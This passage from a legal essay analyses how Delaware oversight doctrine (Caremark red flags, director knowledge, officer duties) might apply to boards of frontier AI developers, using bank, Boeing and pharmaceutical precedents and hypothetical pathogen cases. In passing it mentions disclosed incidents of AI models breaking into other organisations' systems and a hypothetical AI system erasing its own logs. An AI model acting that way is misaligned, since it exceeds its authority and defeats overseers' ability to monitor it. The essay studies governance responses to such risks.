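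- **Letters from senators.** In 2017 Senator Cory Booker asked Regions for information about its overdraft practices. In 2020 he and another senator urged fifteen banks to stop charging the fees during the pandemic. Neither letter accused Regions of breaking the law, and McCormick saw "no cause for alarm" in them.
- **An order against another bank.** Regions' directors had discussed it, but it mainly concerned different violations.
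- **A Federal Reserve bulletin.** The directors discussed this too, and it did cover the practice at issue. McCormick found it "difficult to conclude" that the bulletin was a red flag by itself.

The decisive warning came from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. In November 2019 the Audit Committee received a draft lawsuit in which Lee said that Regions had fired him for objecting to the fees. He explained which law the fees broke. He also said that the group reviewing them had no power to stop them, and that the chief executive had approved a plan to keep collecting them while the bank looked for other revenue.

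The Federal Reserve's bulletin became more significant beside Lee's complaint. McCormick called the complaint the plaintiff's "most powerful red flag", and used the bulletin to show that the directors could have recognised Lee was right. This is narrower than the holding Yim and his co-authors attribute to her, that several warnings, none of them a red flag alone, can amount to one together. Her dismissal of the claims against two directors also supports the narrower reading. Both had retired in April 2019, after the board discussed the bulletin and before Lee's complaint arrived.

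The directors replied that they had acted by hiring a law firm to investigate, and that the bank was already planning to change how it processed payments. In December 2019 the Audit Committee's chair told the board that the changes would take 14 to 18 months. McCormick held that hiring a lawyer was a good step but could not by itself clear the board. Of the timetable, she wrote, "Everyone knows that delay can be intentional." The regulator had found that Regions could have stopped sooner but kept charging while it looked for ways to replace the revenue. She held that knowingly delaying an end to illegal conduct supports an inference of bad faith.

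This helps reconcile the case with *Boeing*, where faulty stamping also continued for years after the board heard of it. Boeing's managers tried to end the problem but failed. Regions could have stopped charging the fees and, on the facts alleged, chose not to because the fees were profitable.

McCormick found that nine of the fourteen directors then on the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and seven would have been enough. She did not decide whether they had acted in bad faith. The directors had tried to discredit Lee as a troublemaker with an unrelated grievance, and McCormick said their points "might ultimately prevail" later in the case. Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal in December 2025. When the directors warned that her ruling would encourage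 a flood of suits, McCormick replied that her court had dismissed nearly 80% of such derivative claims since *Marchand*, according to Reynolds (2025), *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didn't Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue*.

### Unheeded warnings at AmerisourceBergen

*Teamsters v. Chou*, decided in August 2020, involved the same drug wholesaler as the opioid litigation but a different business. A subsidiary sold pre-filled syringes for cancer patients and broke drug safety and purity laws. An affiliate pleaded guilty in 2017. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims* reports $260 million in fines and forfeitures and $625 million to settle civil claims.

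The first warning came in 2007, a decade before the plea, when an outside law firm reported that the division responsible was not part of AmerisourceBergen's compliance system and recommended improvements. The board and its committees allegedly never followed up on any of them, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Explains How AmerisourceBergen Plaintiffs' Caremark Claim Passed Pre-Suit Demand Test* (2020). Later, a former employee filed a whistleblower suit about the subsidiaries' use of "overfill", the extra liquid that manufacturers put in each vial. In 2012 the Justice Department sent a subpoena and the Food and Drug Administration obtained a search warrant. Cohen Milstein's *Delaware Court Says Board Must Properly Monitor Mission Critical Compliance Risk* groups these events into three categories of red flag, all of which the court accepted.

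Each warning concerned this line of business or the gap in its supervision, and each called for a response that a director could identify. The whistleblower's suit also met the requirement that directors had seen the warning, because they had signed annual reports disclosing it. Delaware Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock concluded in his opinion that the company had "operated a criminal enterprise" and that the directors "ignored such red flags as did exist".

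He was assuming that the stockholders' allegations were true, and nobody proved them at trial. A special litigation committee, which a board can appoint to take control of a stockholder's suit, later asked the court to end the case. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Rejects Challenge SLC Member's Independence* reports that the court did so in November 2023. The stockholders therefore survived the first motion to dismiss but did not win a judgment, even though they alleged that specific warnings had gone unanswered for years.

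### Four AI warnings under the same test

Suppose that a frontier developer's model helps an amateur make and release a pathogen, and that the company pays $4 billion to settle the claims. Before the disaster there had been four warnings:

- The chief executive told an interviewer there was a 25% chance that things would go really badly.
- The chief executive and two other directors signed a public sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
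- The head of safety told the board that a filter meant to block questions about pathogens had let through 40 of 200 test requests, in the version the company was about to release.
- A regulator wrote to the board that the company had released the model without a pathogen test that a statute required.

No court has ruled on warnings like these, so the table is an inference from *Boeing*, *Regions* and *Chou*.

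| Warning | Clear need to act? | Seen by the directors? | Similar to what caused the harm? | More than routine business risk? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction estimate | No. It identifies no decision | By the speaker; a plaintiff must prove it for the others | No. It covers every bad outcome and implies no misconduct | Disputed. The stakes are enormous, but it points to no breach of law | Fails |
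| Signed general warning | No. It assigns the task to the whole world | By the directors who signed | No. It mentions no product, pathogen or safeguard | Disputed, for the same reason | Fails |
| Report of a failed safeguard | Yes, unless management is already fixing the filter | Yes, if minutes or board papers record it | Yes. The filter was there to prevent this harm | Yes if the law requires the filter; otherwise disputed | May succeed |
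| Regulator's notice | Yes | Yes, if the directors learned what it was about | Yes, if the missing test would have revealed the danger | Yes. It alleges a breach of law | Most likely to succeed |

The extinction estimate does not show a need to act, because it is compatible with cancelling the model, doubling the safety budget or changing nothing. It also applies equally to every decision the board makes, so if it required action on the day of the interview, it would require action at every later meeting, whatever the agenda. The defendants' argument about everything being a red flag applies here at least as well as it did to Boeing's safety reports.

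To judge similarity under *Boeing*, a court compares the misconduct that a warning implies with the misconduct that caused the loss. A plaintiff would argue that the chief executive predicted a catastrophe and one happened, but "a 25% chance that things go really badly" does not imply that anyone at the company has done anything wrong. The signed sentence doesn't imply it either. Like the senators' letter to fifteen banks, it went to a whole industry, urged a worthy course and accused nobody of breaking the law.

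More specific warnings can also fail to count as red flags. Boeing had received formal notices from its regulator, but they did not count because the directors were not shown to know what the notices were about. A report that a filter let through 40 of 200 requests would look much like Boeing's stamping reports if the next page described a new version of the filter, a date for retesting and steady work by the safety team. The same report would look like Lee's complaint if the head of safety added that management could delay the release but had decided not to because a customer was waiting.

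An extinction estimate would have to change a good deal to count as a red flag. In the example, the chief executive could have told the board, "I think there is a one-in-four chance that this model helps someone make a pathogen if we release it with the present filter, and I recommend that we wait." This statement also gives a probability, but it identifies the model, the route to harm, the safeguard and the decision, and the directors heard it. If they released the model the next day to meet a sales target, a plaintiff would have most of what Brewer had, except perhaps a breach of law.

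The interview could still serve as supporting evidence. If the directors had read the report on the filter, a plaintiff could cite the 25% figure to show that the chief executive understood how serious such a failure might be. The interview would then add weight to a better warning, roughly as the Federal Reserve's bulletin did in *Regions*.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures come closer to meeting the test than its chief executive's estimate does. The company's directors signed the prospectus that disclosed how four models had broken into other organisations' systems, just as AmerisourceBergen's directors signed its annual reports. If a later model caused losses by breaking into a customer's network in a similar way, a plaintiff would have little trouble showing that the incidents were alike and that the directors had seen the disclosure. The dispute would be over whether the board had needed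 to act, which would depend on what the company had done after the earlier incidents. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence is more like the 2007 report at AmerisourceBergen, because it identifies a gap that the board could try to close. But he was describing systems that do not exist yet, so a loss caused by a present-day model would probably have too little connection with his statement.

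### Whether a greater danger should need a less specific warning

There is a good argument that this test suits aircraft and bank fees but not catastrophe. How urgently someone needs to act depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion has an expected cost of $5 billion, about 26 times what Regions paid. An aircraft maker can learn from a series of small failures, each making the next warning more precise. The worst AI disaster might come without earlier small failures, and nobody would be left to learn from it. If judges insist on a specific warning, directors' duties will be weakest for the greatest and least familiar dangers.

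The case law gives this argument some support. Zurn herself, quoting a 2023 decision about Walmart, said a red flag must show that the company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and the second half of that phrase does not mention illegality. In the AmerisourceBergen opioid suit, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) wrote that directors and officers cannot consciously ignore evidence that their company "is suffering or will suffer harm". In a footnote, Zurn also cited another judge, who said no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which one might. Human extinction would be an extreme case. Yim and his co-authors advise boards to be more involved as a risk becomes clearer and the possible harm more serious, though this is advice to clients, not a rule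 of liability.

The results of the cases do not follow the size of the harm, however. The claim over Regions' overdraft fees survived although the fees physically hurt nobody, while the claim against Boeing's directors failed even though they knew from two crashes that defective aircraft could kill hundreds of people. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the plaintiffs' case as an attempt to get stiffer liability for a company that had already caused disasters and promised reform. If known stakes could make up for vague warnings, this suit should have shown it. Zurn asked whether the warnings pointed to the 2024 accident, and did not suggest that a deadlier accident would have changed her answer. A plaintiff could still argue that she did not have to decide how she would treat another crash, because the 2024 accident caused only minor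 injuries.

Treating a general warning as sufficient because the possible harm is enormous would also be impractical. Every frontier developer's board would have been on notice since at least May 2023, when several of the companies' chief executives signed the statement on extinction. After any large loss since then, the directors would be treated as having had a red flag, whatever they had done in the meantime.

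A more modest version of the argument avoids this. A vague warning of immense harm might not oblige directors to halt a model, but it could oblige them to ask questions, which takes little effort. McCormick quoted an earlier decision under which a board that "had notice of serious misconduct and simply failed to investigate" would have to face a claim. A court could extend that reasoning from misconduct to catastrophic danger without abandoning the rest of the test. The extension would rarely matter, though. A board that responded to its chief executive's 25% estimate by ordering a report on catastrophic risk and reviewing it every quarter would be in much the same position as Boeing's. Only a board that never asked questions would face a claim under the extension, and a stockholder could already sue that board for having no system of oversight.

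## From an executive's belief to the board's knowledge

An interview is good evidence of what the speaker believed, but an oversight claim against a board needs evidence of what each director knew. In the Delaware case *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell decision, held that a plaintiff cannot impute one director's knowledge wholesale to the others. Zurn likewise wrote in the 2026 Boeing case that courts examine demand futility "claim by claim, director by director".

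Unlike a director, a company is usually treated as knowing what its officers learn on the job, so a regulator suing an AI developer could argue that the developer knew whatever its chief executive knew. But a stockholder cannot use this rule to show that the other directors knew it too.

### A board of nine

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer's model has helped an amateur release a pathogen. A statute required a test that would have revealed the danger, but nobody ran it. Two of the board's nine members, the chief executive and the president, have each told an interviewer how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction.

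Stockholders who want to sue without first asking the board must disqualify five of the nine directors. Even if a court counted both executives, the stockholders would need three of the other seven. The executives' estimates alone would give the court little reason to count them, because knowing of a danger does not mean knowing of a neglected duty. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the case about Facebook's shares, the Delaware Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that a serious claim against only a minority of directors "will not affect the board's right to control a company's litigation".

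The nine directors who count are those in office when the stockholders file their complaint. Wachtell Lipton (2021), the law firm that represented several of Facebook's directors, describes the threshold as at least half of the "current directors". Someone who joined after the disaster counts as one of the nine but could hardly be liable for it, so replacing directors afterward makes the suit harder to bring.

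Suppose the complaint also alleges that in March the head of safety told the board's three-member safety committee that nobody had run the test and that the statute required it. The chief executive attended and argued against delay, and the committee let the release go ahead to keep a customer.

| Director | What the complaint alleges | Does the director count towards the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Gave an interview; heard the report and opposed a delay | Yes, because of the meeting |
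| President | Gave an interview; no sign that she saw the report | No |
| Three safety committee members | Heard the report and allowed the release | Yes, all three |
| Owner of a supplier | Never saw the report; the chief executive controls the contract that keeps her firm alive | Yes, because she is not independent of him |
| Two other outside directors | Received a note that the committee had met | No |
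| Newest director | Joined after the disaster | No |

The stockholders can count five directors, so they may sue. Without the supply contract they would have four, and the case would end before anyone testified. The interviews do not affect the count. The president is not counted even though he gave one, and all three committee members are counted even though they have never mentioned extinction in public. This count applies the rule from the Facebook case to a hypothetical board, and no court has ruled on a board like it.

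### How a plaintiff could show that the other directors knew

Board minutes are the best evidence because they show who attended, what the directors were told and when. If minutes record the chief executive telling the board that there was a one-in-four chance that things would go really badly, no director who was present could deny hearing it. But minutes prove only that the directors heard those words, and recording a vague warning doesn't make it more specific. Minutes also usually record what the directors did next, which is often the best evidence for the defence. For example, the papers that the pension funds obtained from Boeing before the 2026 ruling showed that the board kept asking about safety.

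A registration statement is the next best evidence of what a director knew. A director who signs an S-1 endorses its contents, which in Anthropic's case include the sentence about concerns over existential risk. Delaware courts have reached different results on what a signature proves. The court in *Chou* treated AmerisourceBergen's directors as knowing what their signed annual reports disclosed. In *Wood v. Baum* (2008), however, the Delaware Supreme Court held that signing a company's financial reports did not by itself suggest that directors knew of illegal conduct. The two rulings are compatible if a signature shows knowledge of what the document discloses but not of what it leaves out. Directors also often authorise an officer to sign for them, so a defendant might say he never read the page in question.

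Under Section 11 of the federal Securities Act, investors can also sue directors who signed a misleading registration statement, without showing that the directors knew it was misleading. Because Section 11 doesn't require that knowledge, liability under it does little to support an oversight claim. Zurn cited an earlier decision holding that such liability would leave the central question of bad faith unanswered.

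When an executive sits on the board, his belief shows what one director believed, but not what the others did. Dario Amodei sits on Anthropic's board, so a plaintiff need not show separately that his view reached a director. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, has no seat, so the plaintiff would have to show that he or someone else told the directors about the missing plan. A court would want the complaint to identify a meeting, an email or a presentation, even though it is natural to suppose that a chief executive who talks about catastrophe at a conference also talks about it to his board.

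Press coverage is the weakest of the four, because it shows only that the information was available. In the 2026 ruling, Zurn quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that red flags are useful only when "waved in one's face" or visible to a careful observer. Amodei's 25% might pass that test, since it is hard to believe that anyone could join Anthropic's board without hearing of it. But proving that all the directors knew the figure would not prove anything more. Coverage is much stronger evidence when it discloses a particular defect and someone brings it to the board, as happened at Boeing in 2018.

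### The first Boeing case

The closest precedent for using directors' public statements to prove their state of mind is *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), which allowed stockholders to pursue claims against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX. The aircraft tended to pitch up because of where its engines sat, so Boeing added software, MCAS, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not properly explained it to pilots or regulators. In both crashes it forced the aircraft down. By 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation.

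The stockholders alleged that Boeing's board had no system for overseeing the safety of the company's aircraft. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for overseeing safety, and the Audit Committee never discussed the 737 MAX's safety from the start of the plane's development to its grounding. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

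The Delaware Court of Chancery opinion then follows the board through the five months after the first crash, in October 2018:

- **5 November.** Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, told the directors about the crash for the first time, a week after it happened. His half-page email assured them that the fleet was safe.
- **12–13 November.** The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software. A director, Arthur Collins, sent Muilenburg a news summary. Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false" and blamed the crew.
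- **23 November.** The board held its first call about the crash. Muilenburg had told the directors that joining was "optional", and nobody kept minutes.
- **December.** At a two-day meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters.
- **February 2019.** The board decided to put off any investigation of its own.
- **10 March 2019.** A second aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

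Five days after the second crash, Collins wrote to David Calhoun, the lead director, proposing that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. He recalled that at another company, where both men had been directors, every board meeting had opened with product safety. In April, Boeing's board set up its first committee on the subject.

Around the same time, Calhoun gave a series of newspaper interviews. Boeing's stated aim was to present the board as "an independent body that has exercised appropriate oversight". According to the stockholders, Calhoun said the board had met very quickly after the first crash, helped to assess the risk, and considered grounding the fleet. They alleged that none of this was true.

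Zurn held that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure, that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it ignored a red flag after the first crash. She then addressed scienter, or guilty knowledge, a requirement that usually defeats such suits. She wrote that "no inference is needed", because the board's own words met the requirement directly. The main evidence was Collins's email, which she took to confirm that the directors knew they should have had a way to receive and consider safety information. Calhoun's interviews supported the same conclusion, since a director who claims credit for monitoring that never happened evidently knows the board should have done it.

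Within three days, the directors' lawyers asked Zurn to make clear that she had assessed allegations and had not found facts, since her opinion stated outright that the board had "publicly lied" (Abrams and Shindel, 2021, *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*). They also disputed the quotations, writing that the interview transcript did not show Calhoun saying the board met within 24 hours of the first crash. Calhoun said that Muilenburg had briefed the board, and when the interviewer asked how soon, he replied that he could not give the hours but it was "very, very quickly". The lawyers wrote that his statement about a meeting within a day concerned the second crash, when the board met within a day of learning that the software might be involved, and that the records supported him. They added that Collins had expressly said he did not believe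 Boeing had a systemic problem with quality. They warned that "no director will dare to raise possible improvements" after an accident if judges treat such emails as proof of bad faith.

Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, and the court approved the settlement in March 2022, so these disputes were never tried. *Boeing* (2021) therefore shows that directors' own statements can help a claim survive a motion to dismiss, but it does not establish that Calhoun lied or that anyone acted in bad faith.

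Missing records also mattered. After the stockholders used their right to inspect Boeing's books, Zurn inferred that any information helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the documents Boeing produced. Abrams and Shindel complained about this inference. The frontier developer in the example would face the same one if its chief executive often spoke of catastrophe in public but no board minutes mentioned it.

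The case also shows that a whole board's knowledge is easiest to prove when the board has no system of oversight. Any director who attends meetings can tell whether the board has a safety committee or ever discusses safety, so all the directors probably know if there is no such system. Who heard a particular warning matters much more when the board has a system and the plaintiff claims that the directors ignored reports from that system.

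### False reassurance and true alarm

An AI leader's warning is almost the opposite of what Calhoun allegedly did. The records could contradict Calhoun's account of the board's own conduct, which implied that the board had a job to do and had done it. Amodei's 25% was an estimate about the future of the world, so no board minute could show it to be false. We also can't infer from an extinction estimate what a board should be doing or whether it has done it.

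The sentence "Our board reviews the evidence on pathogens before every release" would be much more damaging to the developer in the example. If the minutes showed no such review, a plaintiff could argue that the speaker knew what the board was supposed to do, knew it had not done it, and concealed the failure. Leaders who warn about AI often add that their own company is taking unusual care. That claim deserves closer attention from plaintiffs' lawyers than the probability of catastrophe given in the same interview.

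The 2026 Boeing ruling limits this kind of argument. Zurn did not find the federal suit over Boeing's statements about its oversight persuasive, but she discussed two cases in which federal rulings had helped stockholders with claims of insider trading. One was against directors of the home builder Toll Brothers, and the other was against insiders at Fitbit, who allegedly knew that its product did not work nearly as well as the company said. Federal judges had already examined what these defendants knew and explained their conclusions, so Delaware judges gave those conclusions weight. The federal order about Boeing had no such explanation. Without detailed federal findings, a plaintiff suing an AI developer would need the board's own records to set beside a misleading statement, as the stockholders had in 2021.

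### Whose words count against whom

If such a case reached trial, defence lawyers might object that an interview is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The objection fails when a plaintiff offers a defendant's own words against that defendant, who can take the stand and explain them. This holds even if the words were not damaging when the defendant said them. Amodei's 25% estimate would therefore be admissible against him.

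The statement would also be evidence against Anthropic, because an employee's statements about matters within the job are usually admissible against the employer. That would help a regulator or an injured customer more than a stockholder, because in a derivative suit the company is a defendant in name only and receives any money the plaintiff recovers.

The exception would ordinarily let a plaintiff use Amodei's words against the other directors only if they had adopted his statement or authorised him to speak for them. Directors who approve a registration statement adopt what it says, so the S-1 could be useful evidence against all its signatories, even though its wording is much milder than Amodei's. The stockholders in *Boeing* could have argued that the board had authorised Calhoun to speak for it, because Boeing planned the interviews to present the board favourably.

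Statements by staff follow the same pattern. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so his post would probably be admissible against the company but not against its directors. Jacob Coxon posted his warning on the day he resigned, so the company would argue that he no longer spoke as an employee. He could still testify about what a particular executive had told him in private, and the plaintiff could use that testimony against the executive because it would report the executive's own words.

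A plaintiff can more simply use a warning against everyone who heard it, as evidence of what they were told. Suppose the minutes record the head of safety telling the committee that nobody had run the pathogen test. If the plaintiff offers that passage only to show that the committee had heard about the problem, it is not hearsay, because the plaintiff isn't using it to prove that nobody ran the test. Oversight claims depend heavily on what directors heard, so this use of a document will often matter more than the exception for a defendant's own words.

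These rules matter little on a motion to dismiss, because the judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true. At trial, a judge can limit even admissible evidence if it would distract from the issues, as the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI did with talk of extinction. The Court of Chancery has no juries, so its judges have less reason to exclude an alarming remark and can give it little weight instead.

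### The officer's own duty to report upward

An executive who does not sit on the board can also breach the duty of oversight. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, owe this duty. He reasoned in part that directors depend on the officers who run the business day to day for relevant and timely information.

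The officer was David Fairhurst, who led human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. The law firm McCarter & English notes that his job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace". Millard, Frank and colleagues report in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims* that Laster held that the stockholders had adequately alleged that Fairhurst consciously ignored red flags about endemic sexual harassment. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information within his or her own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and to pass serious warnings upward.

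Two commentators have applied the ruling to AI. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an analysis of AI systems that rewrite the way they improve themselves, concludes that the ruling covers a chief technology officer who designs such a system or a chief AI officer who approves its training. One of its examples of a red flag is an internal report that a system has started erasing its own logs. An officer who received that report and told neither the risk committee nor the audit committee would risk liability. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, writes that officers need not guarantee that the technology works, but must make sure that credible warnings are reported upward. He notes that extending the duty to officers "remains debated".

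This duty makes a speaker who has warned the public but not the board unusually vulnerable. Suppose the head of safety in the example, who is an officer, never reported the missing test to the committee. She said on a podcast that the company was skipping tests and that people could die, while her quarterly reports to the board described steady progress. The podcast would be admissible against her and would prove that she knew of the problem and thought it serious, and the board's papers would prove that she had not passed it on. The directors could say in their own defense that they relied on her reports, which would strengthen the case against her. She might answer that she hid nothing because any director could have listened, but mentioning a problem on a podcast is a poor substitute for reporting it to the board.

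A chief executive who gives only an extinction estimate is much less exposed to liability. The duty is to report red flags to the board, and a probability of general catastrophe is not a red flag. The plaintiff would have to find out what the estimate was based on. There was little to report if it came from general reading about AI, but the plaintiff would have a case if it came from test results that the chief executive had seen and the directors had not.

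Officers also have less protection from their company's charter than directors do. Since 2022, Delaware has allowed charters to shield senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not in derivative suits, which are brought on the company's behalf. A plaintiff in such a suit can therefore seek damages from an officer for gross negligence as well as bad faith. In the first Boeing case, the stockholders accused the company's officers of both.

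Despite this exposure, few such suits get far, because the claim against an officer belongs to the company and the board decides whether to bring it. In the January 2023 decision that established the officers' duty, Laster refused to dismiss the claim against Fairhurst. On 1 March, however, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors (Goodwin 2023), and without those claims the stockholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue Fairhurst. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) records that the claims against former officers failed too, so Fairhurst was not held liable.

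The same thing happened in the 2026 Boeing case. The pension funds sued thirteen officers alongside the directors and argued that there was "no daylight" between the two groups' failures. Once Zurn decided that the directors could judge a claim impartially, she let them decide whether to sue the officers.

A board may keep control of a claim against its officers even if it probably faces liability itself. In 2021 Zurn found that a majority of Boeing's directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, but dismissed the separate claim against the officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing it. Muilenburg remained a defendant only because he had also been a director. An AI chief executive with a board seat would be exposed to liability in the same way, but a court would probably dismiss the claim against a head of safety who had no seat.

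A board can sue an officer, and after a disaster it might want someone to blame, but it may also have reasons to avoid a public dispute. Boeing's board removed Muilenburg in December 2019 but called his departure a retirement, which let him keep unvested shares worth about $38.6 million. According to the complaint, as the Delaware Court of Chancery recounted it, the directors feared that a public dispute would reveal how long they had supported him and how little they had done to oversee safety. Vice Chancellor Zurn also dismissed the stockholders' claim over how the board handled his departure.

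## Knowing of a danger and knowing of a breach of duty

Suppose a plaintiff overcame all these obstacles and proved that every director of a frontier developer shared the chief executive's fear. On the day they approved the next model, each of them put the chance of catastrophe at one in four. The plaintiff's argument would run as follows:

1. The director believed that the company's work was very dangerous.
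2. The work was lawful.
3. The director approved it.
4. Therefore, the director consciously disregarded a duty.

A director who knows that a product is dangerous knowingly breaches a duty only if the director also believes that duty requires a particular step, such as a test, a delay or a warning to the rest of the board, and knows that nobody has taken it. Under *Stone v. Ritter*, a plaintiff on either branch of an oversight claim must show that the directors "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations", not just that they thought the product was dangerous.

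A surgeon may believe that one patient in four dies during a certain operation and still perform it on someone who needs it without neglecting her duty. She is equally aware of the danger if she skips checking the patient's blood type to get home early, but then she neglects her duty because she knows that she must do the check first.

Plaintiffs rarely have a confession, so they have to prove indirectly that directors knew they were breaching their duty. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) observes that oversight claims usually depend on what courts can infer about directors' state of mind from external evidence. A belief in danger can be part of that evidence. A director who thinks that only a filter prevents a customer from making a pathogen will struggle to explain why she never asked whether the filter worked, but the plaintiff still has to show that she knew she ought to ask.

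### Why courts leave lawful risks to directors

Citigroup's stockholders tried to make their case without this premise after the bank lost billions of dollars on securities backed by subprime mortgages. They listed warnings that they said the directors must have seen: house prices had been weakening since 2005, foreclosures had risen sharply in 2006, mortgage lenders had gone bankrupt, and rival banks had reported huge losses. In 2009 the Delaware courts rejected the oversight claim. Chancellor William Chandler accepted that the directors might have known the mortgage market was getting worse, but held that this did not show they were "consciously disregarding a duty somehow to prevent Citigroup from suffering losses". The committee responsible for risk had met 23 times in two years, and the stockholders could not say what was wrong with its work.

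Chandler gave several reasons for leaving such decisions to directors. Companies make money by taking risks, and the core of a director's job is choosing how much risk to take for how much return. A judge who looks back at a large loss cannot easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. If twenty boards each accept a 5% chance of ruin after careful study, one will probably be ruined, and its decision will look foolish in court even though it was no worse than the other nineteen. Directors who had to pay for such losses themselves would also avoid risks that their stockholders want them to take.

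These reasons are weaker when the loss is human life. Citigroup's stockholders would have profited if the bank's bets had paid off, and they could protect themselves by owning shares in other companies. People who die in an epidemic did not agree to the risk, and diversifying investments would not protect anyone from extinction.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its directors think the next model has a 75% chance of making it worth $3 trillion and a 25% chance of killing everyone, leaving it worth nothing. The expected value is $2.25 trillion, so a director who considered only the company's value would vote to proceed. The managers of a broadly diversified pension fund would be horrified, but *Citigroup* gives a judge little basis for second-guessing the vote. *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* notes more generally that lawful business risks can harm society as well as benefit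 it, and that Delaware courts nevertheless draw the line at breaking the law.

*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), in the Delaware Court of Chancery, was a harder test of the reasoning in *Citigroup* because the danger extended to outsiders. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to software made by SolarWinds. The attack affected up to 18,000 of its customers, the hackers stole confidential emails and other data, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack. One of its committees had heard a single briefing on the subject and planned another that never took place. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123" until November 2019, although nobody had told the directors.

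Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who had also decided *Chou*, called cybersecurity mission critical for such a company and thought the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight. He still dismissed the suit because SolarWinds had not broken the law, it had at least a minimal system for reporting risks to directors, and the directors had not ignored a warning serious enough to imply bad faith. The stockholders cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and a New York Stock Exchange guide, but Glasscock held that neither set binding rules on managing cyber risk. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have the same difficulty with the risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, which Stanford Law School describes as voluntary guidance rather than positive law.

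The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons Glasscock had given, according to SC Media (2023). He had left open whether directors can ever be liable for failing to monitor a business risk that involves no breach of law, so that question is still unsettled. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a law firm's commentary, had treated it as settled. The firm read Chandler's opinion as recognising a duty to oversee business risk but making it almost impossible to enforce. The two readings differ little in practice, since no Delaware court had held directors liable for failing to monitor such a risk when Glasscock wrote.

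### Why breaking the law is different

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Two years earlier, the company had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two others. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, publicly argued that he knew more about mine safety than government inspectors did. In 2005 he had told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal", such as building ventilation structures. A few days later he wrote that he had not meant to put safety second.

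Massey's stockholders alleged that the directors had let its chief executive put production ahead of the safety laws. Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, thought this claim would survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so a director who knowingly causes a company to break the law for profit is disloyal to it, however large the profit. The Regions Bank decision of 2025 applied the same principle to overdraft fees.

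Strine declined to block Massey's sale to a competitor. That was the question before him, so he did not rule on whether the directors were liable. He warned that the stockholders would lose at trial if the directors had honestly tried to run the mines lawfully and safely but failed. The case never went to trial. The sale went ahead, the right to sue the directors passed to the buyer, and the court dismissed the stockholders' suit in 2017, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page records.

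That page also summarizes an article by the legal scholar Robert Rhee, who treats a knowing violation of law and a failure of oversight as distinct forms of bad faith. The distinction could help a plaintiff suing a board that voted to break the law. Such a board may have an excellent reporting system and have read every report, but the plaintiff does not have to find a gap in the system or a red flag that the board ignored, because the vote itself is the wrong.

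Directors who knowingly let a bank charge an illegal $36 fee are in a worse legal position than directors who lawfully release a model they think might kill millions. This can look perverse, but the usual justification is that a legislature has already weighed the harm of the illegal act, so the judge does not have to. *Splitting Caremark* (2026) explains this in economic terms, saying that the state forbids conduct when it can define the conduct more reliably than it can price the harm.

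The same paper proposes dividing the duty of oversight in two. One duty would be to monitor business and operational risks, and a charter could excuse directors from damages for careless breaches of it. The other would be to have systems for complying with the law, including laws not central to the business. A lawful but lethal product would presumably fall under the first duty. Even under this reform, therefore, a stockholder would have no damages claim against a careless board unless a legislature had prohibited something the company did.

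### Dangers to life that no statute forbids

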